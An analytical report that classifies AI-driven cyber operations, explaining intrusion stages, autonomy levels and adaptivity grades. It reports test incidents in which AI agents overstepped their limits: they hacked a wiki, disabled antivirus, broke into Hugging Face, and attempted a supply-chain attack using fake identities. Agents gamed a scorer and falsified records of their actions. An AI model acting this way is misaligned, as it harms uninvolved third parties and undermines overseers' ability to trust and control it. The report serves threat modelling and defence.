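# Classifying autonomous cyber operations: adaptive attacks and sustained intrusions

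## Cyber operations, AI agents and the two categories

A cyber operation is an organised attempt to enter, spy on, alter or disrupt someone else's computer systems. Criminals run them for money, while states run them to gather intelligence or position themselves to cause damage later. Until recently, people did nearly all of the skilled work and used scripts for the repetitive parts. Since 2025, some attackers have handed much of the skilled work to AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools. An agent can run a command, read the output and choose the next command. In an autonomous cyber operation, an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps without a human directing each one.

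According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one AI developer had, as of February 2026, described an intrusion in which its models did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end.

Anyone who defends a network, or decides whether a model is safe to release, works from a threat model, which is a stated account of who or what might attack, for what purpose, with what capabilities, and against which targets and defences. "An autonomous AI attack" is too vague for a threat model because it covers both an agent that breaks in, copies a file and leaves, and an agent that has to maintain its access to a network for a year. A model that can carry out the quick theft may be very bad at maintaining access for that long.

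### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants the design drawings of a company that makes industrial pumps. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, reading the company's website and its engineers' conference papers to learn who works there and what software they use.

Next, the attacker needs a way in. An exploit is code, or a sequence of inputs, that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended. If the program's maker does not yet know about the flaw, the exploit is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it, and there is no patch to install. Attackers often don't need a zero-day, because they can use an old flaw that the company never patched or get an employee to open a malicious attachment.

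The exploit runs on one engineer's laptop and lets the attacker install a backdoor, which the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) describes as a hidden entry point that bypasses normal security. The backdoor contacts a server the attacker controls. The attacker uses this channel, known as command and control, to send instructions and receive results.

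The drawings are not on the laptop, so the attacker looks for credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens a system uses to recognise its users) and logs in with them to other machines. This is called lateral movement, and it is hard to spot because an intruder with a valid password looks much like an employee. Once the attacker reaches the drawings, the last step is exfiltration, which means collecting the files, usually compressing or encrypting them, and sending them out.

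The attacker in this story copied files, but could as easily have demanded a ransom, wrecked a production line, or stayed in the system without taking anything yet.

### What the Kill Chain and ATT&CK describe

Security analysts have two well-known ways of describing an intrusion step by step. The Cyber Kill Chain comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The paper draws on intrusions that the company's response team saw between 2004 and 2010. The chain has seven phases in a fixed order: reconnaissance, weaponization (combining an exploit with a remote-access program), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

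The order of the phases matters because the model is for defenders. An attacker has to get through every phase, so one successful block anywhere stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts in one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new zero-day exploit. In March the adversary sends the same exploit in a different package from different infrastructure, which evades the December detections, but another block stops it. By June the defenders have layers of defense from weaponization to command and control. In this model the attacker returns with a changed method, and the defender benefits from whatever the attacker reuses.

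The kill chain also includes a human operator. The analysts wrote that intruders get their "hands on the keyboard" at the command-and-control phase, because the malware of the time needed manual direction. An AI agent can now direct the malware instead, and the seven phases remain the same.

The Kill Chain does not specify the kind of operation, so a quick theft and a long espionage campaign can go through the same seven phases. The "installation" phase covers keeping a foothold, whether the attacker needs it for an hour or for a year. The last phase includes theft, sabotage and using one machine to reach the next.

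MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the other reference, ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is the way the attacker goes about it, and a procedure is the specific way a real attacker has done it. Tactics in ATT&CK have no order, and a single intrusion need not include all of them, since an attacker's immediate goals change along the way. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The catalogue has grown a good deal since then.

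Strom and colleagues also warn against naming a culprit from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. The same caution applies to classifying operations. "Persistence" is an ATT&CK tactic, so an analyst can record that an intruder planted something that survives a restart. The analyst cannot tell from that entry whether the operation depended on it or the intruder planted it out of habit.

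Evidence from AI-enabled attacks supports the same conclusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK entries and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, scored 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated weakly with risk (r = 0.27).

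Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had an agent chain the techniques together and decide on the spot what to try next, behaviour for which ATT&CK has no entries. The ranking cannot settle what makes an attacker dangerous, because the score is Anthropic's own, the score awards points for agentic tools, and the ranking covers only accounts Anthropic happened to know enough about. Operations that differ greatly in seriousness can leave technique lists of similar length, and this observation depends less on the score.

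### The advanced persistent threat

One established term, *advanced persistent threat* (APT), does describe a whole adversary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose definitions government agencies and contractors use, lists several nearly identical versions of the definition, all going back to its Special Publication 800-39. An APT is an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that typically wants to establish and extend footholds in an organisation's systems, so that it can take information, undermine a mission, or be in a position to do either later. Such an adversary returns to its goals again and again over a long time, changes its methods when defenders push back, and is set on keeping up as much interaction with the target as those goals demand. For an adversary that wants footholds, this means keeping access.

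Grouping these traits made sense for the adversaries NIST had in mind. An intelligence service that pays skilled staff for years can wait, and its staff will notice when a defender blocks one route and look for another. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, also define such groups by their patience, stealth and iterative adaptation. An analyst who sees one of these traits in a human organisation can reasonably suspect the others.

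That inference is much weaker for AI agents. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute, describes the inability to sustain a coherent multi-stage operation as the most consequential limitation of current offensive agents. The agents can do individual tasks and can often exploit a specific vulnerability when given one. But in the tests the paper reviews, they frequently stopped after a single objective, and a small misconfiguration could distract them from a critical flaw nearby. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar failures, including agents that lose track of the state of the operation or cannot recover from a simple error without human help. Such an agent may adapt quickly within one session and still be poorly suited to an intrusion that lasts a year.

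An intrusion can also last a long time without pursuing a goal or adapting. A plain backdoor with no AI in it can remain on a forgotten server for a year, but the first competent clean-up will remove it.

Agents may not stay weak at long operations. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a zero-percent success rate for GPT-5.2 Codex on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage operations under realistic constraints. Stronger models have appeared since, and the same paper notes that leading models increasingly manage attacks across several machines without special supporting software. Even if agents improve, separate categories are still justified as long as an agent can adapt without being able to sustain an intrusion, because evidence of the first ability is then not enough to establish the second. Classifying every capable agent as an "APT" in a threat model assumes, without checking, that the two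 abilities come together.

### How much of the work the AI does

Cyber operations also differ in how people and AI divide the work. News reports use "AI attack" for several arrangements, which three labels help to distinguish. In an AI-assisted operation, people carry out the attack and use AI for parts of the job, such as writing code or drafting a deceptive email. In an AI-orchestrated operation, the AI carries out the steps, while people set the goal and keep some decisions for themselves. A fully autonomous operation needs no human decisions once it has begun.

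For finer distinctions there is a published scale. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | A person does everything by hand, which is practically impossible |
| 1 | Manual | A person makes every decision and uses conventional tools |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | A language model suggests plans and code; a person carries them out |
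| 3 | Semi-automated | The AI runs whole attack sequences in well-defined settings; a person handles unusual cases and checks results |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | The AI aims to cover the full security assessment, including fixes, under human oversight |
| 5 | Autonomous | The AI handles every task in all conditions with no human intervention |

AI-assisted operations belong roughly at Level 2 and AI-orchestrated ones at Levels 3 and 4. Mayoral-Vilches excludes a system from Level 5 if a person can veto the next step at any point or reviews the output afterwards. His example is XBOW, an AI system that topped the leaderboard of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submission. In 2025 he regarded Level 5 as an aspiration that no system had reached.

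The scale has a few limitations for this report. Its author works for Alias Robotics, which developed the only tool he places at Level 4. He designed the scale for security testing, so it gives credit for repairing flaws, which an attacker has no reason to do. He includes intelligent adaptation in his definition of autonomy, but a threat model needs to separate the two because a skilled human crew adapts constantly without AI. This report's working definition of an autonomous cyber operation is also looser than Level 5. It covers any operation in which the AI chooses and carries out most of the steps, even if a person picked the target or approved the final theft.

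Other writers use the words differently, so it helps to check each writer's definitions. Dotterrer and colleagues call GTG-1002 the first documented autonomous cyber attack. The Congressional Research Service calls it AI-orchestrated, because people reportedly chose the targets and approved the exfiltration, and adds that some researchers doubt it was as autonomous as Anthropic reported. Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive research systems at "Level 3" on its own scale, where that level largely means running without human approval.

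Some cases fall between the labels. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, describes LameHug, malware used against Ukrainian government targets in 2025, which queried a language model over the internet for commands suited to each machine it infected. The model wrote the commands during the attack but did not manage a campaign. Sophos classifies this as "AI-augmented", a category between AI that only produces material for a human attacker and AI that runs the attack.

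Most malicious use is still less advanced. In Anthropic's sample, 560 of the 832 accounts used a model to help develop malware and only 54 used one for lateral movement. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that the urgent problem is AI making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and that defenders who fixate on autonomous attacks risk preparing for the wrong threat. This is persuasive about where most of today's damage comes from, but the autonomous operations that do occur still need to be classified. Their level of autonomy doesn't settle the classification, since people using a chatbot can keep access to a network for a year and a fully autonomous agent can finish the same day.

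### Adaptive attacks and sustained intrusions

Five properties are useful for describing an operation. Its objective is its intended result. Adaptivity is the degree to which the attacker changes actions or plans in response to the target and its defenders. Duration is elapsed calendar time. Persistence, in the technical sense, is the ability to keep or regain access after restarts, changed passwords, clean-up or shutdown. Strategic deception means creating false beliefs in a person or system to advance the objective, which is more than going unnoticed. These properties distinguish two categories of operation. An adaptive attack seeks a bounded result and changes its method in response to feedback until it succeeds or stops. A sustained intrusion is an operation whose value depends on keeping access over time, and therefore on surviving detection and removal.

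Two invented agents illustrate the difference. The first is told to steal a retailer's customer file. It tries a leaked password, which fails, then gets in through a flaw in an old web form, copies the file and leaves the same afternoon. If the retailer's staff discover the break-in the next morning and block all access, the file has still been stolen. The second agent enters a power company's network and is meant to stay there for a year, so that its operator could interrupt the supply in a future crisis. It may steal almost nothing. If the company finds it in the eleventh month and removes it completely, the operator loses most of the operation's value.

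The two categories differ in what the operator loses when access ends. Both agents might run at the same level of autonomy and use many of the same techniques. The one in the power company may well have to adapt more than the thief does, so adaptivity alone cannot separate the categories. Duration cannot either, since a theft that takes six weeks because the attacker keeps failing is still a theft.

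These categories are an analytical proposal and have no official standing. NIST's definition includes several of their elements, but it describes a type of adversary. Neither ATT&CK nor the Kill Chain sorts operations by whether their value depends on continued access.

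## What the operation is for

The thief in the retailer's network and the agent in the power company's network differ because their operators want different results. Five kinds of objective cover most operations: espionage, theft, extortion, disruption, and access prepared for later use. Access prepared for later use always requires staying in the network, but whether the other four do depends on exactly what the operator wants.

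### Which objectives need continued access

Espionage is the collection of information that its owner wants to keep secret. An intelligence service that wants one document, such as a government's negotiating position for next week's trade talks, is finished once it has a copy. A service that wants to read a ministry's email for years misses new messages every day after the ministry locks it out. These operations belong in different categories, but a threat model that lists only "espionage" doesn't distinguish between them.

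A theft usually has to succeed only once, as with the retailer's customer file. The exception is theft of something the victim produces continuously, such as computing power. Criminals who secretly run cryptocurrency-mining software on a company's servers earn money from it only until the company removes the software.

In extortion, the attacker encrypts the victim's files, or copies them and threatens to publish them, and then demands money. The pressure on the victim comes from the missing decryption key or the stolen copy, so the attacker can leave the network before the ransom note arrives. Access matters more before then, because the attacker may need days inside the network to find and destroy the backups. A victim with good backups can restore its files and refuse to pay for the key.

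Disruption also requires only one success if the timing doesn't matter. But if the operator wants the machines to fail on the morning of an invasion, the access has to last until then.

The power company example is one case of access prepared for later use. Another is an ordinary criminal trade in which one group breaks into companies and sells the access to another group. In both cases the operation is meant to obtain access, which is worth nothing if the defender closes it before anyone uses it.

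Operators can also change their purpose after breaking in. A gang that broke in for one file may realize it could sell access to the network for a good price and decide to stay. The operation's category then changes, even though the break-in was the same.

### Objective, task and subgoal

An operation that uses an AI agent involves at least three kinds of goal, although threat models often treat what the attacker wants as a single thing. The operator has an objective and gives the agent a task, which may reveal very little of that objective. The agent then forms subgoals while working on the task, and these may be ones that nobody foresaw.

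In the pump company example, the operator's objective might be to sell a cheaper copy of the pump. The agent's task is to copy the design drawings from the file server. The file server rejects the engineer's password, so the agent forms the subgoal of getting an administrator's password. It may also install a backdoor in case the connection drops, which an analyst could mistake for a sign that somebody wanted long-term access. Analysts should therefore classify an intrusion by the operator's objective whenever an operator wanted the intrusion.

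An agent can form a subgoal that amounts to breaking into a computer even when its operator and its task are both harmless. This requires an agent that can run commands freely, a task it has trouble finishing, and an obstacle it could get around by attacking something. In these cases, the analyst has to ask what the agent needed the access for.

In *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, distinguishes two ways a company's own agent can become dangerous. The agent can become an attack vector if an outsider hijacks it with hidden instructions and uses it as a way in, or a threat actor if it decides on offensive actions by itself. Irregular tested for the second danger in a simulated network of a fictional company, using agents built on publicly available models. None of the agents' instructions mentioned hacking or security.

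In one scenario, a user asked for the name of the company's next chief executive, which was only in a restricted document on the internal wiki. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent. The wiki refused the analyst access, which the analyst reported with an apology. The lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have its subordinates work creatively around obstacles. The lead agent then ordered the analyst to exploit vulnerabilities. The analyst read the wiki's source code, found a flaw, gave itself administrator rights and returned the name.

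The other scenario does involve a malicious person, an intruder in the company's chat system who asked an agent on a backup server to download a file that was malware. The server's antivirus software blocked the download. The agent had instructions to treat downloads as urgent and not to accept errors. In one run it disabled the protection, which the intruder had not asked it to do, and saved the file.

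Irregular names four contributing factors: freedom to run arbitrary code, instructions that encourage initiative, error messages that draw attention to a security barrier, and pairs of agents that keep pushing each other to try again. These factors are plausible, and companies do write prompts like the ones Irregular used. But Irregular also placed the flaw where the agent could find it, and some of the prompts were very forceful. In the backup scenario, the agent was likely to refuse and went ahead in only some runs. The experiments establish that an agent given ordinary office work can turn to hacking, but not how often that would happen in a real company.

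### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the same thing happened to a real company, on a much larger scale. OpenAI was measuring its models with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. Each was supposed to work alone, but on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board that other agents could find. By 13 July about 1,200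 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Around 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They could have stopped there if they had only wanted the answers.

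The agents kept going after they had the flags because they had mistakenly concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check the record of each agent's work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, partly by falsifying records of their own actions.

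The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected it to hold records of earlier test runs, which might contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined in. By that afternoon they were running their own code on those servers and spreading to others. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

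Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and sorted their reasons into overlapping groups. The reasons came from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Ninety-seven agents showed interest in the scorer's code, information about the scorer or direct access to it. Eighty-nine were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 for shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then search for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it.

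The agents understood that the attack was outside the assignment. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Not all of them had a clear plan. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned only that old logs might contain something new. Another agent, which had coordinated much of the earlier work, sent others to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test programs. They found no connection, and the coordinating agent then appeared to lose interest in the attack. This looks like the pursuit of a bounded result, since an agent that had its answer about the scorer had little further use for access to Hugging Face.

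The investigation has serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. So they had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one described a deceptive act so mildly that its summary was misleading.

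The counts of motives come from this automated reading, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely, so the figure of 97 in 100 could easily be off. The broader finding about the scorer is better supported because it also fits what the agents did. They kept working for days after they had the flags, and most of that earlier coordinator's assignments were about ways to make a cheat look legitimate.

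### The other test incidents of 2026

Several other organisations found in 2026 that agents under test had attacked real systems. The agents reached the internet in different ways, which affects what anyone can infer about their aims, although news reports often describe all of these cases as AI "escaping". An agent that breaks out of a closed environment has defeated a barrier, unlike one that somebody connected to the internet by accident, which may also have been told that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

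Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's did not break out. A misconfiguration had connected Anthropic's model, Claude, to the open internet, though it had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic reports four such incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. It disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth in September. It also used Claude to review 9.2 million other transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

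The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The agents' task was to find a piece of protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

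In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people's systems by tampering with software they install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI attributes this behavior to several causes, including the task's difficulty and a faulty prompt that, in a number of runs, led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within the permitted scope. Impossible tasks also led to the Hugging Face attack, so they seem to be part of the explanation. They can't be the whole explanation, because in some of AISI's runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

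Much less is known about Meta's and Google's incidents. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) lists both companies and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among those that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) links the incident with Meta's model Muse Spark to weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. That description fits an escape and a misconfigured test equally well, so this evidence is not enough to count either company's case as an escape.

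AISI then looked for supply-chain attacks in a simulation, where the agents could not reach any live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its test in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

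Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

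The increase from one model to the next is striking, but a completed attack requires both the ability and the decision to attack. The completion rate alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 scored zero because it never tried or because it wasn't good enough. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. The 29.2 percent is a rate for one simulated situation with the safeguards off, so it should not go into a threat model as the chance that Astra attacks somebody during ordinary work.

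### Can anyone observe a motive?

One objection to classifying operations by objective is that nobody can observe an objective. Defenders see logins, commands and network traffic, not what a foreign intelligence service wants, and it is not clear what it means for a language model to want something.

The objection is partly right, but an analyst can classify an operation without a full account of its motive. The analyst has to establish whether the operation loses its value when access ends, which is often possible without knowing whether the drawings were for a rival company or a state laboratory. The instructions, the logs and the choice of targets all provide useful evidence.

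Instructions are the best evidence of the task. According to OpenAI, the prompt in AISI's July test identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, which is good evidence that AISI did not ask for an attack on an open-source project. However, the prompt did not say how the agents could use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed to the attack. Instructions are poor evidence of an operator's objective when the operator has reason to hide it, since a criminal can tell an agent that an intrusion is a security test.

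Logs record what an agent did after it reached its apparent goal. The OpenAI agents kept going after they had the flags, which rules out the simple explanation that they were stealing answers. Logs also show whether an intruder copied a file and left or kept returning to check that its way in still worked.

When the logs include an agent's chain of thought, it is evidence of what the agent was working towards, but the justifications in it may not be the reason for what the agent did. The Indian Express reports that AISI's follow-up study of Mythos 5, published in October, found that the model would agree that attacking a target would cause harm and then attack it anyway. It often concluded wrongly that real people were simulated but never made the opposite mistake, whereas honest confusion should produce some errors in each direction. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the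 model's reasoning leaned towards whatever let it carry on with the task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that Anthropic's September assessment of its own four incidents likewise contradicts the explanation the company gave in July.

The choice of targets can further narrow down what an operation is for. The agents in the OpenAI test went to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs, which a thief looking for money would have little reason to do. In AISI's test, the Mythos 5 agent pursued two software developers unconnected with the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that it had followed coincidental matches in keywords and internet domain records. Someone investigating from the developers' side might have looked for a grudge or a valuable secret and found neither, because the agent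 had picked the developers by mistake.

Investigators can restart an AI agent from a point in its transcript with one fact changed and see whether it does the same thing again, which they can't do with a human attacker. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed the target was simulated, the edits should have lowered the rate.

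Anthropic also ran replays, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models in similar conditions. In his criticism, the software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. That set-up made the attack possible, but the three other models mostly didn't attack in similar conditions, so a good part of the explanation must lie in the model.

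Replays have their own weaknesses. Anthropic's started from one moment in one transcript, and a model may treat a replay as another test. Replays also require access to the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated the internal research model and restricted access to it, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it or run it again.

Most victims will never see the agent's prompt or chain of thought, or be able to rerun the model. Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI only later confirmed that they had come from one of its own evaluations. Until then, a defender could reasonably have mistaken the intrusion for espionage or preparation for something worse. Defenders can still record what the intruder took, what it looked for and whether it tried to come back. That is often enough to assign a provisional category, even when they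 can only guess at the operator's objective or whether there was a malicious operator.

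## How far the attacker adapts

An attacker adapts by repeatedly acting, observing how the target responds, and revising its next action. The revision can be as small as correcting one command or as large as dropping the whole plan.

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a small adaptation made in 2026 by an AI agent in an extortion operation known as JADEPUFFER. After failing to insert a credential, the agent found that software it needed was missing and issued a corrected series of commands within 31 seconds.

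The loop fails if the attacker misreads the response. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that in the GTG-1002 operation Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. An agent that treats a failed step as a success has no reason to revise it, so somebody has to check its results.

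### Six grades of adaptivity

The scale below is this report's own proposal. It grades an operation by the largest kind of change for which there is evidence.

| Grade | What the attacker changes | What a defender could observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed script | Nothing | The same actions in the same order on every machine, including some that could never work there |
| 2. Preset branches | Its choice among responses that the author wrote in advance | Behaviour that differs between machines, but is always the same under the same conditions |
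| 3. Repair of a failed step | The details of one step | A failed command, then a version that corrects that particular error |
| 4. Change of route | The method | Attempts of one kind stop after failing, and a different kind begins that uses something the target revealed |
| 5. Response to a countermeasure | Its actions or plan, after defenders act against it | A change soon after a block or a password reset that makes sense only as an answer to it |
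| 6. Learning carried between targets | Its approach to later targets | Later victims see fewer of the attempts that failed on earlier ones |

A countermeasure here means an action that a person or security program takes against an intruder after detecting suspicious activity. A login page rejects a wrong password no matter who enters it, so getting around it is a change of route, not a response to a countermeasure. When the agent in Irregular's simulation disabled the antivirus software that had blocked its download, it was responding to a very simple countermeasure. A human defender who keeps changing tactics is much harder to deal with, and some capability tests now include one.

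An attacker can reach a high grade of adaptation without the lower ones. A criminal might study which passwords worked last week and then release a new script that uses only those. The criminal has applied lessons from earlier targets to later ones, but the script can't fix a step that fails. A threat model should therefore specify whether the people or the agent adapted. In the Lockheed Martin example, people repackaged the exploit between December and March, and the malware itself did not adapt.

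An adaptive attack, as defined earlier, changes its method, so the category starts at grade 4. An attacker that only repairs failed steps keeps the same method, so some fast automated thefts are neither adaptive attacks nor sustained intrusions.

Machine-learning security researchers use "adaptive attack" in another sense, to mean an attack designed against a defence the attacker already knows about. Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot to catch requests for malware. Old malicious prompts test the filter poorly because their writers didn't know about it. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how the filter works and writes prompts to get past it. The first prompt may succeed, without any feedback from the target. In this report's sense, an intruder can adapt by changing routes several times in a network whose defences it knew nothing about beforehand. The two senses overlap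 when an attacker keeps querying the filter and rewriting the prompt, but a good result in one kind of test is no evidence about the other. This report never uses the term in the machine-learning sense.

### Worms that spread fast without adapting

Speed and damage are poor evidence that an attacker adapts, as two well-known worms show. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help.

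Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms in November 1988. It reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm exploited flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and used the trust that some machines placed in others. Morris expected administrators to try to block the worm by faking signs that a machine already had it, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when it seemed to find a copy. This rule caused much of the damage, because machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt.

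Morris wrote the rule to defeat a countermeasure he expected, before any defender had acted, so it is a preset branch. Within days, administrators worked out how the worm spread and circulated fixes, and the worm could not find another route.

NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread in June 2017 from an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It used leaked exploits along with passwords taken from the memory of infected machines. It disabled companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also checked for certain antivirus products and behaved differently if it found them, but its developers had programmed all of these responses in advance. Researchers soon discovered that a file with a particular name would stop it from running on a machine, and existing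 copies could not adapt to ignore the file.

Recent attacks that probably involved AI need the same caution. In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports, citing the monitoring company GreyNoise, that one campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and the list of targets, and went from a first foothold to administrator control within minutes. That is fast, but nothing in the account indicates that the attacker had to change its approach.

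### The six-hour credential campaign

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a campaign from the second quarter of 2026 in which AI agents made corrections as they went. The attacker, who was probably after money, first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker then put together a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The scanning and harvesting followed playbooks written in advance. The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and compromised thousands of third-party credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*.

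Agents handled three parts of the work without a person: managing the scans for vulnerable systems, fixing problems as they came up, and rotating the IP addresses that the traffic appeared to come from. They can't have carried out the original break-in, because the attacker built the agent framework afterwards.

The playbooks belong to grade 2 and the troubleshooting to grade 3. The address rotation is harder to grade because the published accounts don't include what triggered it. The agents may have switched addresses because a target had blocked one, which would be a response to a countermeasure, or they may have switched every few minutes regardless, which an ordinary script could do. The evidence therefore supports grade 3 and no higher.

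Google's researchers also found an exposed server running a separate system called Recon, which managed more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Help Net Security lists a file named KNOWLEDGE.md and a directory named "memory" among its contents. An agent needs a store like this to carry lessons from one target to the next, but its presence doesn't establish that the agents did so. For grade 6, an investigator would have to show that a result at one victim changed what the agents did at another.

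### The July operation against Taiwan

An operation against Taiwanese government systems, which Tenable dates to 1–4 July 2026, provides better evidence of a change of route. Dream, an Israeli security company, recovered the attackers' workspace, an archive of 1,395 files, and published its analysis in August. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that the attackers' framework launched 12 waves of attack, with up to eight agents working in parallel. The agents compromised 85 government accounts, extracted more than 2,500 personnel records and set up persistent access on one government web application. The operation also reached a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

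The framework chose what to try next through a process called "Learning Cycles". According to CyberScoop, it searched vulnerability databases, code repositories and security research for techniques that suited the target's systems. It then scored possible attack sequences by their chance of success and shifted its effort to the most promising. Separate agents checked each finding before the framework treated it as confirmed, which was a sensible precaution given how often Claude had misreported its results in GTG-1002.

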